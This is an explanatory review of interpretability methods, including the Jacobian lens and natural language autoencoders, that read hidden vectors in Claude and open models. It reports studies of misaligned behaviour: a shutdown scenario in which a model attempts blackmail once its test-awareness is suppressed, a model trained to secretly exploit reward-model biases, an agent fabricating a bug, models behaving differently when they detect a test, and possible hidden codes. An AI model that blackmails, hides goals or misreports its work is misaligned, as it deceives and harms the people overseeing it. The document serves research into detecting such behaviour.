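The lens can also show the depths at which successive steps of a calculation appear. Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The first intermediate result, 21, ranked first in the readout at around depth 71. The second, 42, did so at around depth 79, and 49 ranked first only near the end. To check this order, the researchers altered each intermediate result at one layer at a time, using average hidden vectors instead of the lens. Altering 21 changed the answer only at around depth 71, and altering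 42 changed it only at around depth 79.

A separate analysis of the same sum in Sonnet 4.5 shows that later layers treat the intermediate results differently. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely, while replacing 42 with 63 made 70 (63 + 7) more likely. But replacing the lens vectors of 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition must happen outside the J-space, and the readout contains its result but not how the model computed it.

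The swap also works on a planned word. After "The soldier marched into the night," the readout contained "fight" before the model had begun the second line, which ended in "coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the direction must have influenced the line before the model reached the rhyming word.

These examples make the method look more reliable than it is on average. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that swapping France for China changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. Over the full set of countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials. It worked in 42 of the 48 trials on countries and in none of the 48 on numbers. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the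 total number of successes to 101.

Most failures occurred when the original word was only weakly present in the readout. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that differ from the lens vectors for number tokens. These results don't distinguish between the two.

### What a swap reveals about English

The researchers also asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the J-lens readout contained the Chinese answer, the English words "big" and "bigger", and the word "Chinese". Swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the output to 长 ("long").

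The directions that the lens decodes as English words therefore help to produce a Chinese answer, which makes it hard to dismiss the English in the middle layers as an artefact of the lens. But a direction for large size shared by all languages would have the same effect, and the lens would still decode it as "big".

Evidence from single components fits the idea of concepts shared across languages. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues applied the lens to a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates one of the model's feed-forward layers. One of its features responds to a direction for which the lens lists "water", "água" and "eau", along with common French words such as "avec" and "dans". For the direction the feature writes, the lens gives "eau". Features for love and game follow the same pattern. The model seems to combine a concept with an indication of the language and then produce the word.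 The researchers present these three features as illustrations, so we can't tell how much translation works this way.

### Information that bypasses the J-space

A model can use information that never appears in the readout. The clearest case is the count of characters in a line, which earlier work had found represented along a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku's hidden vectors. When Sonnet 4.5 simply continued a passage with lines of limited width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no number tokens appeared in the readout. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not affect the line break.

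The results were different when the model was asked for the count. On one passage, it answered 46, number tokens appeared in the readout at 20 positions, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. The pattern held across 11 passages. Someone who used the lens only during ordinary writing would have concluded that the model wasn't counting.

A word can also appear in the readout without affecting the model's output. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping Spanish for French in the hidden vectors made the model name French as the language and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as the author, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to questions about the language almost every time and left the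 continuations largely unaffected.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues then suppressed the J-space more broadly. At each position, they removed the ten most active lens directions over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was already likely to output. The strongest suppression cut Sonnet 4.5's score on two-step questions from nearly 100% to nearly zero. Performance hardly declined on multiple-choice exams, judging sentiment and finding an answer in a passage, but it fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 on translation, summarising, analogies and sonnet writing.

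The model's performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps replaced the missing internal ones. It is harder to explain why performance fell on open-ended trivia questions but not on multiple-choice questions about facts. The researchers describe this as a difference between flexible and automatic processing, but acknowledge that they can't predict which kind a new task will involve.

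### Instructions to think or not to think

Instructions change the contents of the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" rose to the top of the readout, although nothing about fruit appeared in the model's output. When it was told to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared in the readout first and "seven" in later layers.

Neither example is strong evidence of deliberate control. In both kinds of task, just mentioning the target in the prompt made it appear in the readout on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it made it appear only slightly more often. Saying the target was irrelevant made it appear less often than just mentioning it did, while telling the model not to think about it had little effect.

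In a larger test of such orders, which used 40 concepts, the concept reached the top five tokens in nearly every trial, whatever the instruction. The readout also contained words beginning with "fail" in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%. In the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither kind of word appeared when the model was told to think about the concept.

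Words like "damn" may be a response to having failed to suppress a thought, or to the instruction to suppress it, which was present in every one of these trials. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the two.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

A readout can contain an assessment that the model hasn't written down. In one prompt, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain is gone. At the word "is" in the remark about pain, the assistant model's readout contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose was a standard 1,000 mg, it contained "safe" and "safely". The base model's readout contained "pain", "now" and "feels" in both cases.

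The most consequential example is a safety test in which Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant. It finds out that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. Early in the prompt, before the model had written anything, the readout contained "fake" and "fictional". At the passage about the affair, "leverage" appeared as well.

The researchers removed 28 lens directions for words such as "fake", "simulation" and "benchmark", and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

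| | No removal | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Recognising the test seems to have been one reason for the good behaviour. It can't have been the only one, since the model still refused in 93% of runs, often on ethical grounds. However, the comparison is with removing nothing. Removing 28 unrelated directions of similar strength would show how much of the increase comes from losing these concepts and how much from general disruption.

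The lens is less convincing as a general detector. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues scored transcripts from Opus 4.6 by how strongly "fictional" and "simulation" featured in the readout relative to 100 unrelated words. Rewriting test prompts to look like real use lowered the score on all 11 sets, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. But only ten of 16 evaluations scored higher than ordinary conversations. Because the score is based on just two words, it will probably miss many cases, and it could also rise in innocent discussions of fiction.

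The lens can detect a goal that was trained into a model. One test model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that rates its answers, and to hide that it did so. At the start of its replies, even to a question such as "What is 17 times 23?", the lens ranked "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 tokens. Neither word appeared there in a comparison model without the hidden goal, and the logit lens did not find either word in the model that had it. The researchers already knew which words to look for, which made the task easier than discovering an unknown goal.

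### Training that changes the readout

If the J-space contains words that a model is inclined to say, training the model to say certain things in one situation might change how it acts in another. To test this, the researchers interrupted transcripts of Haiku 4.5's work, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical considerations relevant to the task. The later tests did not ask it to reflect.

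In one test, the model had to summarise the work of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and invented one. A grader scored the summaries from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting it as real. After training, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more prominent in the readout taken before the model began its summary.

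Removing the lens directions for 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22, nearly its original level, and left the untrained model at 0.25. This is good evidence that training worked through these directions. On a second test, with hidden instructions to deceive users, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 directions raised it to only 0.23. The same removal made the untrained model worse, raising its score from 0.38 to 0.48. At least part of the improvement from training on this test did not depend on the removed directions.

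### What a list of tokens leaves out

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it has no entry for a concept whose name takes several tokens. In the email scenario, "blackmail" appears only as "black", and the reader has to guess the rest. In a question that depends on photosynthesis, the lens can show at most "phot".

A variant called the template lens builds a vector for each of about 12,700 common words from the average hidden vector just before that word appears. It finds "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" directly, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes gives the final answer too early. Another variant trains a model to propose short phrases, so it is more like the decoders that write whole sentences.

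Even with a complete vocabulary, a list of words doesn't show how the words relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe an animal with eight legs or eight animals with legs. This makes precise claims hard to check. In one experiment, an automated investigator judged 18 claims about what was going on inside Opus 4.6 in six transcripts. On four transcripts, it did about as well with J-lens readouts as with a decoder that writes sentences. On another, where the model gave an even number after being asked for an odd one, it scored 4.5 out of 10 with the J-lens and 10 with the decoder. The decoder had an advantage, though, because the reference answers came from earlier work that used it.

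In roughly the first third of the model, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Either these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or the average Jacobian is a poor guide so far from the output. An experiment that didn't use the lens indicates that the model itself changes at about that point. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues replaced a country's token embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In the early layers, the hidden vector lay between the two countries in rough proportion to the mixture, but from about depth 38 it lay close to one or the other. The early layers may still contain readable concepts in a form the lens can't pick up. The researchers also can't make sense of some readouts from later layers, and they don't know why.

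The lens also can't show that everything important in the model takes verbal form, because it selects directions by their effect on words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore don't claim that monitoring the J-space would catch every harmful plan. A habit that training has reinforced strongly enough might bypass the J-space, as the line-break count does.

Dehaene and Naccache think that decoding the J-space gives considerable insight into content that the model doesn't report. But they also recall an earlier Anthropic study in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers bore little resemblance to its actual calculation. They suspect that the J-space also leaves out how the model calculates, although they consider the evidence incomplete. The sum with 4 and 17 fits their suspicion, since the lens showed the result of that addition but none of the steps leading to it.

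### Tests on open models

Nearly all of these figures come from Claude models, whose weights Anthropic hasn't published. In at least one independent check, Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. His commentary appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the collection to which Dehaene and Naccache also contributed.

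Others can at least repeat the method, because Anthropic has released code for computing the lens and Neuronpedia offers an interactive version for open-weight models. The lens needs only a modest amount of text and no training, so reproducing it takes far fewer resources than reproducing a large feature dictionary. Repeating the split between the J-space component and the remainder on several open models would be especially useful, because that experiment provides the main evidence that such a small part of a hidden vector matters so much.

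## Translating hidden vectors into sentences

A Jacobian-lens readout is a list of words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", and the reader has to work out how they relate. Decoders that write whole sentences can state the relation, but a fluent sentence can still be wrong. Trust in these sentences should depend on how researchers check them, and the usual check is weaker than it seems.

### Asking questions about a vector

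Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training. The researcher copies a hidden vector into a second prompt, such as "dog: an animal; violin: an instrument; x:", where it replaces the vector at "x". The model is then likely to continue the prompt with a short description of whatever the copied vector represents.

An activation oracle, a term coined by Karvonen and colleagues, is a model fine-tuned to answer questions about a vector, such as which language the text is in. Researchers must train it on vectors for which they already know the answers. In one example from a dataset by Pan and colleagues, a user tells the assistant to build a paradox out of quantum mechanics, so the researchers know what a correct description of the assistant's replies should mention.

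In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question moved the scores by up to 10% in either direction. The oracles also gave confident but invented answers. Asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one produced a theory about memorable brand names. These oracles were trained on narrow data, so better ones may have fewer of these problems. But the question will always be a clue to the answer. For example, an oracle asked whether a vector represents the user as Russian can answer "yes" from the question alone.

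### How a natural language autoencoder works

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026, describes a vector without any question to guide it. Chalnev independently developed a very similar method at about the same time. An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the target model, the one whose vectors the researchers want to read:

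- **The verbaliser** turns a hidden vector into text. A fixed prompt asks for a description, and the hidden vector, suitably rescaled, replaces the token embedding of one special token in that prompt. The verbaliser then writes four or five short paragraphs.
- **The reconstructor** turns the text back into a vector. It has only the target model's layers up to the one the hidden vector came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map with an offset converts its own hidden vector at the last token into an estimate ĥ of the original h.

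Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖². In the released versions, both vectors have length 1, so this error equals 2 − 2cos(h, ĥ) and depends only on the angle between them.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because each word it writes is a discrete choice that gradients can't pass through. For each vector, the verbaliser writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor turns each one into an estimate of the vector. Training makes the descriptions that give more accurate estimates more likely, so nobody has to label the data. Suppose that three descriptions lead to cosines of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The errors are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so training raises the probability of the third description and lowers that of the first.

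This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to be about the vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on initial training for that. Before reinforcement learning, they had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the features a language model would probably use to predict the next tokens. They trained the verbaliser to produce these lists from the matching hidden vectors, and the reconstructor to produce the vectors from the lists. The verbaliser therefore starts by imitating another model's guesses about what a vector contains. During reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages it from drifting far from this style. In early experiments without the initial training, the text in some runs became garbled while reconstruction kept improving.

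After the initial training, the descriptions explain about 30–40% of the variance in the hidden vectors, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%. The remaining error is still large, typically between 45% and 63% of the vector's distance from the mean (√0.2 and √0.4), so a description can leave out a lot that the model uses.

The method also requires a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every vector in a text of more than about ten thousand tokens is impractical.

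### Editing a description to change the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written anything more, the description already mentioned "rabbit" as the likely ending. They then replaced the rabbit words with mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two estimates to the hidden vector:

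h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖, with Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original

With a large enough α, the second line stopped ending in "rabbit" and most often ended in "mouse" or "house", but the edit succeeded only about half the time. Replacing the original vector with the whole reconstructed one had no effect on Opus 4.6. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made that word more likely everywhere.

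A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered it with a random vector. The edit contained no numbers, so it must have affected something that came before the choice. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

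NLA descriptions can also suggest where to look for the cause of a fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began and before the prompt gave any plausible reason for it. This led the researchers to suspect training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they later found such examples.

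### Test awareness in the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the NLA to look for cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so. They picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, generated a description at each, and counted the whole transcript as showing awareness of the test if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 descriptions.

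Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement for general readers, reports that the descriptions contained signs of test awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding. In the destructive-action test, the model never mentioned a test in its output. The rate was below 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

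These percentages are hard to interpret because a transcript counts if the grader flags the description of any one of 50 tokens. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The low rate on claude.ai implies that false alarms are much rarer than that in ordinary chat, at most about one in 5,000 descriptions. They could be more common on benchmark problems, which look more like tests. Sampling can also miss real cases. In the blackmail scenario, the NLA found awareness less often than the model expressed it in its written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the percentages only for comparisons.

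The comparisons mostly came out as expected. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the NLA's measure, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more like real use did not raise it on any of 11 evaluations. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they point out that it could be tracking the artificial style of the prompt or the format of a benchmark, and that none of these experiments shows that it is a belief about being tested.

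### Finding a hidden motive

A better test starts with a model whose hidden motive the researchers already know. Marks and colleagues had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of the biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this model to an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to find the common motive behind the odd behaviour.

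Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the motive in 12–15% of audits, while agents without one did so in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA's training text did not mention the fictional study. Its information about the study probably came from the model under investigation, since both of the NLA's parts started as copies of that model.

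The NLA thus improved the agents' odds of success at least fourfold, but they still failed in at least 85% of audits. The result also depended on the layer. An NLA that read vectors from just before the middle of the model produced terms related to reward-model bias, while one that read them from two-thirds of the way through named individual biases but not the idea that connects them. An auditor of an ordinary model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, simple searches worked well and the NLA added nothing.

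### The white jacket

The description of the carrot couplet also quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer," though the prompt contained nothing like it. Such details are called confabulations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found them at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat during training.

The descriptions were right more often about a text's general theme than about names or quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, a description might correctly identify the Joseon dynasty but name a source the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable than those that appeared once. The researchers therefore read descriptions for recurring themes and look for independent evidence before trusting a particular claim.

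A reader can use the original text to catch an invented detail, such as a jacket, but not to check a claim that the model "is planning to mislead the grader". The accuracy tests covered only claims about the input, so for claims about the model's plans, the NLA provides only its reconstruction score.

### A false sentence that finds the right vector

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hidden vector after "dog bites man" is (3, 3, 1) and the one after "rain delays train" is (0, 1, 4). The reconstructor adds up a fixed vector for each word it recognises: (2, 0, 0) for "dog", (0, 2, 0) for "man", (1, 1, 0) for "bites" and (0, 0, 1) for "joke". The words in the last two rows of the table have their own vectors. Suppose also that the model isn't planning a joke.

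| Description of the "dog bites man" vector | True? | Reconstruction | Cosine with (3, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog bites a man. | Yes | (3, 3, 0) | 0.97 |
| A man bites a dog. | No | (3, 3, 0) | 0.97 |
| A dog bites a man, and the model is planning a joke. | No | (3, 3, 1) | 1.00 |
| An animal attacks a person. | Yes | (1, 2, 2) | 0.84 |
| Rain delays a train. | No | (0, 1, 4) | 0.39 |

"A man bites a dog" is false, but it identifies the vector as well as the true sentence does: its reconstruction has a cosine of 0.97 with the right vector and 0.17 with the vector for rain and trains. The false remark about a joke improves the score because the word "joke" happens to move the estimate in the right direction. The vague but true sentence in the fourth row scores worse than both false ones.

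A real reconstructor responds to word order, so it would probably separate the first two rows a little. The result in the third row doesn't depend on ignoring word order. Any reconstructor turns text into a vector, and the score compares only vectors, so a false clause raises the score whenever it moves the estimate closer to the original vector.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to pick out the vector, but not that it correctly describes what the vector does. In their example, the first part of a description lists words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second part describes the model as deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough for the reconstructor, replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might hardly change the score.

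An intervention could separate the two claims, because they imply different effects from changing the vector. The reward experiment was an intervention of this kind, and its evidence came entirely from the model's changed answers, not from the reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld add that independent checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour and hardest for hidden goals and deception, the cases people most want an NLA for.

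Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a partial reply. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, removing a true claim worsened reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim related to the text also worsened it more than removing an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score reflects how closely a claim relates to the text, and that true claims matter more because they are usually the closest. The trends were noisy, and the experiment didn't include claims about the model's reasoning.

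### How often a false claim passes

It follows that false claims can pass the test. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) measured how often they do in a released NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Denamganaï used the NLA's own reconstructor to turn each candidate description into a vector, then chose the description whose vector was closer to the real hidden vector.

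The judge picked the right description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. It picked the right description 60.2% of the time when the alternative was a copy with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The 95% confidence interval for that result, 47% to 73%, includes the 50% expected by chance. A human reader would have less information than this judge, which had access to the hidden vector.

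The geometry explains the gap. The reconstruction already misses the true vector by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves it by about 1.6 degrees, in a direction nearly at right angles to the existing error. For right-angled steps on a sphere, the cosines multiply:

cos 22° × cos 1.6° = cos 22.06°

The reconstructor's error therefore grows by only about 0.06 degrees, which matches Denamganaï's measurement for descriptions with one false claim. Light paraphrases that kept every claim intact increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as a false description in nearly the same words.

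Chalnev had already seen a milder form of this. Denamganaï reports that descriptions from Chalnev's decoder could be matched to the right vector among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. Yet linear probes classified the same vectors better than the decoder did. A description can be detailed enough to identify a vector and still omit or misstate the property someone wants to know about.

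In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for a Qwen2.5-7B model by changing each to a false alternative. Reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. But the test is insensitive, as the angles above suggest, and in a control it detected a topic known to be in the vector only 28% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the other 98% of the claims were false or missing from the vector. The score does seem to depend on the gist of the text, because reconstruction held up under paraphrasing but got much worse when Dingeto masked the content words. Probes also recovered the gist about three times as accurately as specific facts, which suggests that many of the specifics were never in the vector.

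### Private codes

Two models trained together could also develop a code that only they can decode. Dingeto found this in all five standard training runs on artificial texts with known contents. The verbaliser used false wording that its own reconstructor relied on, but most of the effect disappeared with a separately trained reconstructor.

The evidence from full-sized NLAs is more reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. Denamganaï found that a typical rewrite by an outside model moved the estimate by 2.1% of the distance to a description of another conversation.

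But these tests detect only codes that depend on exact wording. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained an NLA that started with implausible descriptions, such as a claim that a baking recipe is about dogs. After reinforcement learning, it explained 68% of the variance, against 70% for a normally initialised NLA. A grading model judged 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6% for the normal version, which had started at 21%. Zhang and Turner use the word "plausible" because they can't rule out that an odd description is somehow true of the computation.

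If "dogs" has come to stand for recipes, "canines" will probably work too, and paraphrasing won't expose the code. This experiment is the most direct evidence against inferring that a description is accurate because the vector can be reconstructed from it, since two NLAs with nearly the same reconstruction score differed tenfold in how plausible their claims were. It also shows how much an NLA's initial training contributes to making its descriptions seem sensible.

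Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the target model by training small linear classifiers along with it, so that chosen facts stay easy to recover from its hidden vectors. A separate probe can then check the verbaliser's claims about those facts. In a small pretrained model, Pythia-160M, the probe still caught false claims reliably after an adversary had edited the descriptions to get high reconstruction scores. However, a new verbaliser stated the chosen facts correctly only 44–46% of the time. Someone must also decide in advance which facts matter, so RECAP gives up the NLA's main advantage over a probe.

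### Usefulness and confabulation rise together

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured a description's usefulness and its confabulation separately, because a reconstruction score mixes the two. To measure usefulness, they gave a judging model only the description and asked it about the original text or the target model's behaviour. To measure confabulation, they also gave the judge the text and had it check every claim in the description against it.

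The descriptions became more useful during training. One test used pairs of sentences such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", where knowing the topic doesn't help. At the start, the correct answer was about two to three times as probable with the right description as with the description of the other sentence. After a few hundred training steps, it was 3 to 11 times as probable. Descriptions from a trained NLA therefore contain some information about who did what.

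Confabulation rose at the same time in all three open models that Lek and colleagues trained on. The rate stayed flat in Anthropic's experiments, possibly because the models and judges were different. In Anthropic's four released NLAs, the judge found 76–93% of claims unsupported or contradicted by the text. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description offered "Kristopher Ellis" and two other names. The description was still correct that the sentence was about a real name, which is enough to answer many questions and to reconstruct the vector fairly well.

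The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in Denamganaï's experiment, had the highest of those rates, 92.6%. Denamganaï assumed that the verbaliser's original descriptions were true and changed one claim in each. If confabulation was anywhere near as common in that experiment, many comparisons were between two false claims, which would push the result towards 50% however well the reconstructor responds to truth. The 60.2% is therefore poor evidence of how well an NLA separates true claims from false ones, though the measured angles don't depend on the original descriptions being true.

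### Rewarding more than the average vector

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. Suppose a hidden vector is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and a description correctly states that it is horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities, but the average of the two that remain is (0, 0), the same as before. For vectors of length 1, the lowest expected error depends only on the length of that average,

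2 − 2‖average‖

so it is 2 with or without the description. The verbaliser gets no reward for a true and informative statement.

Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the hidden vector, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" in the description to choose (1, 0). The reward sums the reconstructor's performance over many noise levels. The table compares the two methods on the same target models. "Correct answers" refers to questions about the source text, and the last column counts problems in each description, such as repetition or unclear wording.

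| Target model | Method | Correct answers | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard NLA | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Standard NLA | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | Standard NLA | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

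Flow-NLA confabulates less in every model and is about as useful for questions about the text. It does slightly worse at predicting the behaviour of two of the three models. Most of its claims are still unsupported, which isn't surprising, because the new reward doesn't measure truth either, and a false claim that helps remove noise is still rewarded.

### Example texts instead of descriptions

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, avoid descriptions altogether. Their maximally activating example metamodel (MAEM) is a language model that takes a vector v and writes a text x that should produce a similar vector when the target model reads it. The score is the best match at any token in the text:

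s(v, x) = max over t of cos(v, hₜ(x))

Anyone with the target model can check this score by running the text through it. No second model is trained alongside the first, so training can't produce a code shared between two models.

One MAEM was trained for Qwen3.6-27B. On hidden vectors from new texts, a single example from it reached an average cosine of 0.80 after subtracting the mean vector. The best passages found in 10 million tokens of ordinary text reached 0.60, and text from an NLA reached 0.64–0.74. In another test, a judge saw eight texts for a steering vector and had to choose the right concept from ten.

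| Method | 334 text concepts | 119 behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| NLA | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Jacobian lens | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Search of ordinary text | 61.4% | 51.3% |

The differences between MAEM and the NLA are too small to show which is better. The NLA did better on two of three tests of reading unspoken content in the middle layers.

The MAEM is easier to check partly because an example shows only that a certain text produces a similar vector. The reader has to work out what the examples have in common and what the model does with it. For the vector after "dog bites man", a good example might be "cat scratches boy", which could suggest animals, injuries or short sentences. The examples also miss some things entirely. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained small additions to the model to respond to a secret trigger. Of the examples for the direction that detects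 the trigger, 69% contained it when it was an ordinary word such as "violin", and none did when it was a three-digit code.

Texts that strongly activate a feature are not always the most informative about it. Sets of eight MAEM texts, produced from the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, activated 89% of the features, and activated 30% of them more strongly than any passage in the corpus did. But an automatic labeller described the features less well from these texts than from ordinary passages, perhaps because the texts were less varied.

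## Whether the vectors form a language

Lenses and sentence decoders turn hidden vectors into words, but this doesn't show that the vectors are a model's internal language. If they were, a dictionary and a grammar would be enough to read them.

Most accounts of language include four things: units that speakers reuse, rules for combining them, meanings that stay fairly stable across contexts, and users who share all three. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) emphasized combination most. They argued that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, so thoughts must have parts that can swap roles. Hidden vectors meet each requirement to some extent, but not in the way English does.

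### Units, rules and stable meanings

Feature directions are the best candidates for the units of a language, because researchers can find the same direction in many prompts and swap it for another. But some of what the vectors contain isn't divided into separate units. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count along a continuous curve, which a feature dictionary has to split into overlapping ranges. Words aren't continuous in this way, since there is no word halfway between "dog" and "cat".

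Even a clear-cut feature can need one direction for writing and another for reading. Suppose a model writes "dog" as (1, 0) and "pet" as (1, 1), with strengths x and y. The hidden vector is then (x + y, y). Its dot product with (1, 0) is x + y, which mixes the two features. To recover x alone, a later layer has to use (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from the direction that wrote it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the general point that probes, which read features, and steering vectors, which write them, are different mathematical objects. They are easy to confuse because a computer stores both as lists of equal length.

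Adding word vectors, the most obvious way to combine them, loses word order. If "dog" is (1, 0) and "man" is (0, 1), their sum is (1, 1) whichever one bites the other. A model can avoid this by giving each role its own components. If the first two components represent the biter and the last two represent the one bitten, "dog bites man" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and "man bites dog" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). Real models preserve some information about roles, since descriptions from trained decoders help to distinguish "Alice lent Bob a book" from "Bob lent Alice a book". This shows that the roles can be recovered, but not what rule the model uses to combine them.

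A direction's meaning is only partly stable. The Jacobian lens needs a different matrix for every layer, and Yao and colleagues warn that moving a direction from one layer to another relies on the assumption, usually unstated, that both layers use it the same way. Words also change meaning with context, so directions differ from words only in degree here.

The model's own layers are the closest thing to users of this language. Earlier layers write to the residual stream, later ones read from it, and training fits them to each other. Researchers can test whether other models use the same code, and whether the same model uses it when it answers questions.

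### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden vector at the last token. In principle, that one vector therefore identifies the entire prompt, which seems to show that the vectors are already readable.

The proof treats the distance between the two prompts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as x² − 2 is zero at only two points on a line. If even one choice of weights gives the prompts different vectors, random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving them the same vector. Gradient descent doesn't change this, because a training step can stretch or bend a region of weight space but, outside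 exceptional cases, can't flatten it to zero volume.

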